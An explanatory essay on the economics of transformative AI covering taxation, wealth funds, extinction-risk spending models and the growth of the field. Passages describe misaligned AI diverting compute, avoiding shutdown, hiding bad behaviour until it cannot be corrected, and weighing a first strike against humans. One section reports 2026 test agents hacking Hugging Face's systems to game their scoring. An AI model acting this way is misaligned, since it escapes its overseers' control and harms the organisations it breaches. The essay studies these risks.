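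As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax. A permanent 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as taking 20% of all wages and 20% of the wealth people already own. It reaches rich people who live on capital, but it does not discourage saving. Someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now, or invest at 10% and buy $88 worth next year, so the reward for waiting is still 10%. A tax on capital income would reduce that reward. Replacing every American tax would require a consumption tax of about 37.5%. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so Korinek and Lockwood pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone.

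The weakness of this plan is that it does not redistribute ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel note that capital, and control of the machines with it, could still become completely concentrated under a flat consumption tax. Rich people might also postpone their spending if they expected a later government to cut the rate.

Eventually a consumption tax might have little to collect. AI systems might own much of the capital and use it for their own purposes, or a few owners with everything they want might reinvest the rest. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital itself, and they compare the choice of rate to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes a fraction $\tau$ each year, people get more now, but after $t$ years the stock is only $(1-\tau)^t$ of what it would have been. Suppose people value every 1% increase in consumption equally, and value next year's well-being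 at $\beta$ times this year's. The best rate maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left[\ln\tau+t\ln(1-\tau)\right],$$

which gives $\tau=1-\beta$. People who value next year at 96% of this year should take 4%, and less patient people who value it at 90% should take 10%. The productivity of the machines drops out, because it multiplies consumption by the same amount at every tax rate.

The simple answer depends on how much people care about lean years compared with rich ones. If they care more than the formula assumes, fast growth is a reason to take more now, because they will be rich later anyway. Under one such assumption, with capital growing 20% a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%. That would pay people more than twice as much as the 4% rate at first, but the 4% rate would pay more within 15 years.

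Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asked why an autonomous AI would "allow" people to tax it. If people still control AI, he expects capital taxes to be fairly easy to adopt, since most countries already tax dividends and profits, partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. If people have lost control, he doubts that taxation will mean much, and a government that no longer governs could not use the formula to set a tax rate.

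Taxing monopoly profits is attractive because it does not discourage useful investment, but the profits may come too late for the people who lose their jobs first. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's profit initially grows more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so the government must also tax workers whose pay AI raises, such as software architects, until the profit is enough. The tax needed to restore displaced workers' old living standard rises and then falls as output grows, but the tax needed to give them an equal share of the gains keeps rising.

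### Shares, funds and promises

Governments could avoid some of these problems by acquiring capital early. A public wealth fund that owned a tenth of a country's capital would earn 4% of national income if capital's share were 40%, and 9.9% if that share were 99%. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance, because the fund would pay out the most when revenue from wage taxes had collapsed.

Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals instead. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that people must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would soon concentrate again. They also note that dividends would grow with the economy, whereas a government would have to keep raising a basic income, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against each increase. Shares might be politically safer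 too. A government that no longer needed its citizens could end a basic income in a single budget, but canceling shares registered to millions of people would attract more attention. Either way, people would depend on the courts to uphold their claims.

AI companies could also sign a Windfall Clause, committing in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Signing costs a company almost nothing, since the profits may never come, and it requires no new tax law. But if the profit threshold is too high, the companies may owe nothing. In Goldstein and Salib's picture of 2045, even a profit margin of 50% would give each of the four AI companies only 0.7% of world output, so none of them would owe anything under a promise to share profits above 1%. The promise is also voluntary, so most companies might never make it, and a company that became more powerful than its government could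 break it.

### Keeping human work valuable

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argued that societies can choose whether new technology replaces workers or makes them more productive. In their account, workers have gained most when they had enough power to influence that choice.

Korinek and Lockwood summarize a formal argument by Korinek and Stiglitz for steering technology this way. A firm that buys a robot slightly lowers the wages of everyone who does similar work. Economists usually ignore this effect because other people gain what the workers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz count it because transferring the gain back to workers is costly. Taxing robots can then be worthwhile if it steers firms toward tools that raise the value of human work, even if output is a little lower.

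Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $45,000. A $6,000 tax on the machine would keep the worker employed and cost society $5,000 a year. If the machine's cost fell to $5,000, the tax would have to exceed $45,000, and society would give up $45,000 a year for every job it protected. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering stops working once labor has lost most of its value. Trammell and Patel think steering could not last anyway, because higher wages would make it more profitable to build machines that replace people.

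Steering could still give workers time, while they are needed, to bargain for shares or tax laws that would outlast their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood also see a lasting use for steering in making the things people consume cheaper.

Weinzierl would rather subsidize work than pay everyone a basic income, because he worries about how societies would cope if most people stopped working. Korinek and Lockwood think payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social ties or political stability. Subsidized jobs might provide those benefits, but they would not restore bargaining power.

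### How the remedies compare

Growiec and colleagues compared the long-run effects of these policies in a single model, in which AI software eventually becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing. If people must still do some tasks, income goes to workers and to owners of physical capital, such as compute and robots. After full automation, nearly all of it goes to the capital owners. Under every policy except universal basic capital, the government pays out the revenue as a basic income.

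| Policy | Effect on who owns capital | Effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | more equal | lower |
| Tax on capital or compute | none | lower |
| Sale of permits to build compute and robots | none | lower |
| Tax on land or energy | none | slightly lower |
| Tax on consumption | none | slightly lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software | none | no lasting effect |

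The ranking is the same under partial and full automation, but ownership matters much more under full automation. If workers still earned 60% of income, perfectly equal ownership would equalize only the other 40%. Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes more than Growiec and colleagues do, because they count the investment that a capital tax discourages and Growiec and colleagues do not.

The tax on compute needed to make up for lost wages depends heavily on growth. Suppose a country's output is $80,000 per person and workers receive 60% of it, or $48,000. AI then cuts the labor share to 20%, while owners of compute receive half of all income. The government taxes the compute owners' income to bring workers' average income back to $48,000.

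| What happens | Wage income per person | Transfer needed | Compute income per person | Tax rate on compute income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles | $32,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 | 20% |
| Output rises 10% | $17,600 | $30,400 | $44,000 | 69% |
| Output doubles, but foreigners own 80% of compute | $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 within reach | 100% |
| Output rises tenfold and the labor share drops to 1% | $8,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | 10% |

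The transfer is easiest to pay for after an explosion in growth and hardest if AI replaces workers without adding much output. A 69% tax would discourage people from building compute, so the actual tax base would be smaller than the table assumes. In the first case, a consumption tax of about 15% would raise the same amount if people still consumed two-thirds of output, though workers would pay part of it. The government would also have to raise the payment regularly, because a payment fixed at $16,000 would fall from 10% of output to less than 2% in ten years if output grew 20% a year.

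The AI Futures Project has proposed that countries cap the production of compute and robots, auction the permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The auctions would let governments collect money before anyone builds the hardware. Growiec and colleagues think companies would find permits harder to evade than a tax.

All of this requires a government that is willing to pay. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, because people can have power through their ability to do great damage as well as through their work. For instance, technology that let more people engineer a virus might force governments to keep listening to them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment under the essay that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A population able to blackmail its government would also give the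 government a reason to control or shrink it. This reply is convincing, and it is a reason to set up funds, shares and taxes while governments still need people's work.

### Countries with no AI industry

Compensation would be hardest to arrange across borders. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines that made their plentiful labor more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines no longer need workers. Each country's relative income would then depend mostly on the capital it already had. Natural resources would help some countries, and the Gulf states already attract American data centers because of their oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of those in poor countries, including about half in South Africa.

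A country that taxed the little capital it had might lose it. Suppose investors own equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At 100% a year, this would take one year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but they fear that a country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions.

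Countries that import AI can at least tax its sale. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public capital fund on their sales in each country, so that moving a data center abroad would not reduce what they owe. The revenue might be small, though. If a country spent 10% of its income on foreign AI, a 20% tax would raise 2% of national income, and the country's own residents would pay most of the tax if competition had already pushed the price down to cost. The problem also may not show up in official statistics, because when profits flow abroad, inequality among the people who remain may fall even though the country as a whole is poorer.

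Other proposals would share the gains directly. According to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust proposes a "global dividend", and Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which private AI companies operate within rules set by governments. A dividend of $1,000 a year for each of 7 billion people would cost about 6% of world output today, or only 0.6% if output rose tenfold. But the recipients could not vote in the countries that paid them, and those countries would not need their work, taxes or military service.

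## Whether modelling AI as a production input hid misalignment

Most of the economics of transformative AI assumes that a data center's income reaches its owner. Otherwise, a government could not tax the owner on that income, and a family could not live on shares in the data center. The standard models treat AI as an input like electricity or steel, which does the work its owner bought it for and earns the owner money. Misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend, cannot occur in such a model because an input has no aims. Critics charge that this convention also kept economists from considering the danger.

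The models leave out misalignment, and their equations show where. The economists may not have overlooked it, though, because several of them have written about human extinction.

### Where misalignment drops out of the equations

In Restrepo's model, the amount of any kind of work $\omega$ that gets done is

$$X(\omega)=L(\omega)+\frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}.$$

Here $L$ is the labor people put into that work, $Q$ is the compute assigned to it, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to do one person's work. The compute assigned to all kinds of work cannot exceed the world's total. Restrepo studies a competitive equilibrium, in which people and compute go wherever they add most to output and each input earns its marginal product.

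Once $\alpha$ is finite, compute assigned to a task performs it. The model has no term for an AI system that uses the compute for something else, or does the work badly and reports that it went well. The allocation maximizes output, so no compute serves a purpose that nobody chose, and income from compute goes to its owners. Restrepo uses a high $\alpha$ to represent the extra compute that would make up for a missing human touch, and one could represent the cost of supervising an unreliable system the same way. That would not work for a system that resisted supervision, since giving it more compute might make the problem worse.

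The simpler task model makes the same assumption with less notation. In it, a machine differs from a worker only in its cost and the tasks it can do, so automating a firm's paperwork and automating its security are the same kind of decision.

This matters more as machines take over more sensitive work. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing, and in the long run of his model, AI systems do most of the bottleneck work. They would therefore make most of the important decisions and supply much of the force that protects property, while the owners of compute still collected nearly all the income. Restrepo assumes this arrangement would hold without explaining why. The chapter mentions existential risk only as a problem for AI to work on, alongside asteroid defense.

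Suppose AI systems diverted 1% of the world's compute to their own aims and reinvested everything it produced, so that the diverted compute grew 50% a year. The owners of the rest consumed part of their income, and their compute grew 20% a year. After about 21 years the two parts would be the same size. Overall growth would speed up throughout, so anyone who looked only at output would think the economy kept improving.

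Omitting misalignment makes little difference to the growth results, because machines that build more machines can produce very fast growth whether or not people control them. But the results about who receives the income depend on people controlling the machines. Restrepo's argument that average wages would rise does too, because, as Benzell objected, a powerful AI might not leave workers the resources for a zone of their own.

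### Korinek's lecture and the NBER volume

The clearest admission of a blind spot appears to be in a lecture Korinek gave at a December 2025 workshop on the world after AGI. He divided his subject into "the good" (faster growth), "the bad" (lost work and inequality) and "the ugly" (risk and alignment), and said that he unfortunately did not have very much to say about the last.

The rest of the talk makes the remark less damning. When he reached the ugly part, he said that people need an income to survive and dislike great uncertainty, inequality and very rapid change, and that anyone aligning AI with human values should include these preferences. He said the main economic challenge was weighing the expected harm from disaster against the expected benefits of AI, which might include much longer lives. He objected that a handful of executives were making this choice for everybody.

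That objection is strong, and it is ordinary economics. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of bringing the world gains worth 100 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe with losses worth 3,000. The world should expect to lose 55. A developer that collects a tenth of the gains and bears a thousandth of the losses should expect to gain about 9, so it goes ahead.

Korinek also said that the economy does not need people, and that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" could work perfectly well. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 summary of his research, he had called helping to align AI with human values "one of the highest-value research priorities". He was clearly aware of the problem, but he dealt with which values AI should serve and who should bear the risk, and said little about why an AI system might end up with different aims.

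The NBER volume on transformative AI is better evidence for the charge. Agrawal and colleagues report that the organizers asked participants to assume the technology would arrive and to work out what it would mean for their own subject. Only the last of the sixteen chapters, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is mainly about existential risk. The organizers' own research agenda lists AI safety among its nine grand challenges, but few contributors to the volume worked on it.

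### The argument in 2008

Economists had met the objection long before, in 2008, when Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, and that the future would then depend on that AI's goals. Hanson, reasoning from earlier growth transitions, expected many projects to trade improvements with one another, so that none got far ahead.

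Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analysis was full of opaque agents much like people, only cheaper and more numerous. He thought the important things would happen when somebody changed how these agents' minds worked. Hanson answered that every useful model leaves out almost everything, and that what matters is which omissions mislead. He added that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are people or AIs.

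Yudkowsky thought Hanson had made AI too human, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about production inputs, since Restrepo's compute has no mind at all. Both models leave out a capable agent with unfamiliar goals. Hanson did so deliberately. He later argued, in a 2009 post, that it mattered more for robots and people to share a law that kept the peace than to share values, much as people already live among strangers who want different things. His answer works as long as the robots have something to lose by breaking the law, which depends on how far ahead any one of them can get. How much Yudkowsky and Hanson each worried about misalignment therefore depended on how fast they expected AI to progress and how widely they expected that progress to spread.

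### Growth against the chance of extinction

Economists who wanted to include catastrophe usually added it to a growth model as a probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He attributed that risk to a superintelligence misaligned with human values.

In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. The best policy is to use the AI until the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

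How long that takes depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much if $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2. With $\gamma=1$, people should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the threshold drops to five. Life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all.

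Jones called the risk rates "completely made up". His richer model avoids them by calculating the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives only a limited amount of well-being, so it justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. If death rates halve and the calculation gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. That figure is hard to believe, and it follows partly from treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones noted that many people do not think the two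 are equally bad.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), a chapter for the NBER volume, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The baseline case is simple enough to work through completely.

People spend a share $s$ of output on safety every year for ten years. At the end of the decade AI either kills everybody or does not. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Money can remove at most half of that, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The chance of extinction is therefore

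$$\delta(s)=0.5\%+0.5\%\times 2^{-10s}.$$

American regulators value the life of an average person at about $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption. After ten years the average person has fewer years left, which brings the figure down to about 135, and discounting the future by 1% a year brings it to about 122. Jones sets $\gamma$ at 2. The best share then satisfies

$$4.2\times 2^{-10s}=\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}.$$

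The left side is the value of the safety that one more dollar buys. The first dollar buys $4.20 worth, and later dollars buy less as the easier reductions in risk run out. The right side is the value of the consumption that people give up for that dollar, which rises as they consume less. The two sides are equal when $s$ is 15.8%. Spending at that rate cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

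| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of output per year | Remaining chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also count one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

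Jones ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn parameters, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, spending anything is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 0.24%.

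The risks he assumed are modest by the standards of the field. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For comparison, he notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of the population. In Stanford GSB (2026), he says the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American output would be more than $310 billion a year.

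The case for spending far more than the world does now looks strong, but the 15.8% figure is much less certain. Nobody has seen what hundreds of billions of dollars a year would do for alignment research, so the model's assumption about the effect could be wrong in either direction. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, a few hundred researchers with enough time might do more than an enormous budget. The model also cannot compare spending with delaying AI, because it assumes that AI arrives on a fixed schedule.

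### Learning about the danger, or outgrowing it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied delay in adopting a new technology. Each sector in their model can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may have harmful uses. Society starts with some probability that there will be a disaster and lowers it the longer none occurs. If that probability starts at 50%, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, it falls to 27% after ten years without one and 12% after twenty. If a disaster occurs, some sectors can't switch back.

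The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. Unregulated firms tend to adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A technology that grows faster should spread more slowly if a disaster would be very damaging, because the damage grows with the technology's power. A regulator who can't set a separate tax for each sector could still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

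Acemoglu and Lensman were thinking mainly of disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and the way people learn about risk in their model suits these harms better than it suits misalignment. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it, and badly once they can't, would produce years of reassuring evidence. The model also treats each sector's chance of being unable to switch back from AI as independent of the others, whereas an AI takeover would prevent every sector from switching back at once.

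Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell made the size of the risk depend on the economy. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the danger of extinction rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Poor societies are relatively safe and very rich ones can afford protection, but societies in between face a "time of perils". Growing quickly may therefore be best, because it shortens this period. A danger of 0.2% a year would add up to a 33% chance of extinction over 200 years, but only 18% over 100 years. Faster growth helps in this way only if the danger comes from each year that passes. If it comes from building a particular technology before anyone knows how to control it, as misalignment may, faster growth leaves less time to learn how.

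The most direct treatment so far is *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which is about AI takeover and misalignment ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of human extinction). Growiec and Prettner gave two reasons to expect a takeover. One is the competitive pressure to cut out slow human decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues also described. The other comes from how developers train AI. Systems learn to do whatever earns a high reward, and almost any long-term goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

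They also explained why it is hard to give AI good aims. High intelligence is compatible with any goal, people cannot state exactly what they want, training can produce goals other than the ones developers specified, and there may be no second try after a takeover. They calculated that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The exception is a planner who thinks well-being can rise without limit as consumption grows.

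The economist Joshua Gans (2024) wrote that adopting AI when its harms are uncertain was "not a new question in the literature". Some economists, including Aghion's co-author Charles Jones, treated AI as a production input in one paper and extinction as a possibility in another, so the strong form of the claim that the input model hid misalignment does not hold.

### What economics can offer alignment

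Economists also have a large body of theory about people who act for others but want something different. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, applied part of it to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). No employment contract covers every situation, and neither does the reward a developer uses to train an AI system. In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its way because the reward does not cover vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in a person's contract. The robot has none of these unless somebody builds in a substitute.

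Economists have found that paying more for whatever is easy to measure can lead workers to neglect the rest of the job. A warehouse that doubles its pay per box may get more boxes packed but more vases broken, so a flat salary can be better. This is useful advice for designing rewards, but it depends on workers taking some care without being paid for it, which an AI system may not do. The theory also assumes that the agent wants the reward on offer, so it fits cases where a developer specified the wrong goal better than cases where the system learned a different goal from the one specified.

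A related theory concerns agents whose employer can't see how hard they work. Suppose hard work raises a project's chance of success from 40% to 80% and takes $10,000 worth of effort. The employer must offer a bonus of at least $25,000 for success. The worker then expects to receive $20,000, which is $10,000 more than the effort is worth, and economists call this difference an agency rent. If a more capable agent found the same work ten times easier, the bonus would drop to $2,500 and the rent to $1,000. Nothing in this calculation makes an agent more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Hanson made a similar point in 2019 against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would gradually lose control to AI systems that only appeared to serve them.

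Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked into this in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us about AI Risk?* (2020) and found that the literature settled little either way. Its models rarely include an agent much cleverer than its employer, and they usually assume that somebody enforces the contract. In the example above, the worker can work or be lazy but can't take over the company. The theory therefore helps estimate how much an AI agent might take for itself while its contract is enforced, but it is almost no help in judging whether enforcement would last.

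Korinek and Avital Balwit connected misalignment and structural risk in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) by separating direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everybody else. An obedient pricing system that helps its owner collude with competitors is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better engineering may fix a system that misunderstands its operator, but conflicts between the operator and everybody else need laws and institutions, because the operator has no wish to fix them. This distinction is probably the most useful thing economics has added to the subject, but it also moves attention toward social alignment, the half of the problem that economists already know how to handle.

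Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's chapter in the NBER volume treats AI agents as economic actors in their own right. In Agrawal and colleagues' summary, these agents may coordinate perfectly and get around regulations written for human psychology. Agents that set prices could collude on a larger scale than people ever have. Hadfield and Koh want institutions designed for such agents, including changes to contract law and market oversight.

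In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assume that some AIs will be misaligned and argue that humans and such AIs would each have reason to attack first. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If rights to own property and make contracts allowed the two sides to trade, and trade raised the value of peace to 6, neither would gain by attacking first.

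In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) worked out how the law might do this. People would own "algorithmic corporations" run by AIs, which could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. AIs need money and especially compute to achieve almost anything, so the AIs running such a company would guard its assets and avoid fines. If a fraud gained the company $1 million and courts caught one in five such frauds, a fine above $5 million would deter the fraud, provided the company had enough assets to pay it.

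This is the closest economics comes to including an AI with its own aims, but the approach stops working in some cases. Fines don't deter an agent that expects to end up beyond the reach of the courts, or one that could take more than the law could confiscate. An AI may also gain very little from trading peacefully with people, because human work adds almost nothing to output in the long run of Restrepo's model.

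### Catastrophe as a given number

Most of these models put a value on reducing a danger without explaining what causes it. Jones remarks that his framework would apply equally well to asteroids or climate change. That generality helps in deciding how much to spend, but it also means that nothing in the mathematics is specific to AI. The initial 1% risk stays the same whether developers are careful or reckless and whether AI systems are obedient or deceptive. Growiec and Prettner explain at length why misalignment might happen, but their two main questions are how much risk to accept and how much to pay to avoid it. The race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013 does derive the chance of disaster from competitors' choices, but it assumes that a team that skimps on safety is more likely to build a dangerous AI.

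Events in 2026 would have been a good test. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This looks a lot like the incomplete contract that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described, since the agents seemed to pursue a measure of success instead of what the testers wanted. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

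None of the models of catastrophe described here accounts for these incidents or includes a way to do so. The most recent version, Growiec and Prettner's revision, dates from April 2026. In Jones's model, raising the initial risk from 1% to 2% increases optimal spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of output, but the model has no rule for how much a given incident should change that risk.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns only from whether a disaster has happened. If people began the year thinking there was a 10% chance that a technology was dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, a year of break-ins that fell short of disaster would lower their estimate to about 9%. But if such break-ins happen in half of all years when the technology is dangerous and in one year out of twenty when it is safe, a single one should raise the estimate from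 10% to 53%.

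## How the economics of transformative AI became a field

For a long time, people wrote about the economics of transformative AI, but few institutions were devoted to it. Hanson announced his growth model on a futurists' mailing list in 1998, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy had to ask economists to review the case for explosive growth. Between 2023 and 2026 the subject gained a research agenda, a conference volume, university programs and senior posts at AI companies. Some of the funding for this work came from companies whose products the economists study.

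### The NBER conferences

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto in 2017. The volume that followed in 2019, edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, included chapters by Aghion, Jones and Jones on growth explosions and by Korinek and Stiglitz on income distribution. Most of the book, as Agrawal and colleagues recall, was about narrow systems that did one task well. But the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told the conference that the brain is a computer made of meat with "no magic" in it, and that he doubted people could do much that computers would not eventually do.

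The economist Shane Greenstein founded the NBER's initiative on digital economics and AI with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports it today along with Microsoft. Korinek and Stiglitz presented their paper on steering technology at an NBER conference in 2020, but transformative AI did not have its own conference until 2025.

In November 2024, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal published a research agenda as a Stanford working paper. Korinek's summary for NBER lists eight subjects. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), has nine "Grand Challenges". The one missing from Korinek's list is transition dynamics, or what happens on the way to an economy with transformative AI. Adding it makes sense if wages can rise for years and then collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's example.

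The same three economists organized a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the participants to suspend disbelief and assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed. The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means millions of AI systems at least as capable as the world's best minds in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Each author then had to work out what this would mean for one area of economics.

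The instruction let specialists in taxation or labor markets use what they knew without first settling when such AI would arrive. It also made every result conditional on its arrival, so Restrepo's vanishing labor share is not a forecast.

The conference produced sixteen studies. The table matches them with the nine challenges, though only roughly, because several chapters touch on more than one.

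| Challenge | Chapters mainly about it |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Restrepo on work and growth after AGI |
| Innovation | Benjamin Jones on research; Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on abundant genius; Mullainathan and Rambachan on algorithms in science |
| Income distribution | Korinek and Lockwood on taxes |
| Decision-making power | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on centralization |
| Geoeconomics | Athey and Scott Morton on countries that import AI |
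| Information flows | Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet on who will still produce original information |
| Safety risks | Charles Jones on spending to prevent extinction |
| Human well-being | Stevenson on meaning without work; Ludwig and colleagues on algorithms that help people choose |
| Transition dynamics | Manning and Aguirre on which workers can adapt |

Of the other four chapters in NBER's table of contents, two are about AI agents, one is about the organization of firms, and one is about economic statistics. Three chapters cover innovation, one covers safety, and one covers decision-making power. NBER rules allow authors to analyze policies but not to recommend any, so editors who wanted governments to act had to make that case elsewhere.

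### Universities and funders

Korinek directs the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. Brynjolfsson's lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has a program on the same subject. The lab's *Economics of Transformative AI* describes studies of how advanced AI, possibly including AGI, would affect skills, wages and firms, and says that understanding of AI's economic effects lags behind the enormous sums invested in it. Agrawal is at the University of Toronto, so three people at three universities wrote the agenda and edited the volume. This quickly gave the field a common vocabulary, but questions the three did not think important were less likely to get a chapter.

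Open Philanthropy influenced the subject more than its few grants suggest. It published Davidson's report, funded the Epoch review that tested his argument, and paid for the most detailed survey of what economists expect from AI. It sells no AI, but it is not neutral, because it has long regarded advanced AI as a serious danger.

Anthropic funds outside research through its Economic Futures program, which offers grants, partnerships and credits for using its models, and also pays for policy development and data. Credits are a cheap way to help researchers, since running a model costs the company less than it charges. They also encourage people to study the model they can use for free.

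### Economists inside AI companies

OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji as its chief economist in 2024 (AI CERTs). On April 28, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an Economic Advisory Council of eight economists to advise it on AI's effects on jobs and growth. They included Korinek and Tyler Cowen, as well as Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and Silvana Tenreyro, who had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England. Restrepo and Chiara Farronato of Harvard joined on May 9. The council's advice contributes to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks AI's effects on work. Korinek said his role was to provide research guidance and comment on Anthropic's assessments (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*).

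Google DeepMind advertised for a chief AGI economist in January 2026. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported that the advertisement extended well beyond productivity to scarcity and the distribution of power and resources once AGI exists. On May 8, Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) reported that the company had given the post to Alex Imas. According to AI CERTs, the job includes publishing peer-reviewed research and advising the company's product and policy teams. Those duties could conflict if the research found that a profitable product harmed workers.

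In July 2026 Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. Quartz (2026) reported that trustees are paid only for their time, own no shares, and are chosen independently of managers and investors. By then Korinek had taken leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

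Economists also work at organizations that measure AI but do not sell it. Tom Cunningham, lead author of the paper on recursive self-improvement, is a researcher at METR. Epoch AI published Erdil and Besiroglu's review of explosive growth and Barnett's forecast of subsistence wages before all three went on to Mechanize.

At least four of the sixteen studies in the NBER volume have an author whom Anthropic or OpenAI had appointed to some role. Four of the ten members of Anthropic's council contributed: Korinek as editor and author, Restrepo and John Horton as authors, and Ioana Marinescu with a comment on another chapter. Chatterji co-wrote the chapter on firms. Restrepo joined the council about four months before the conference.

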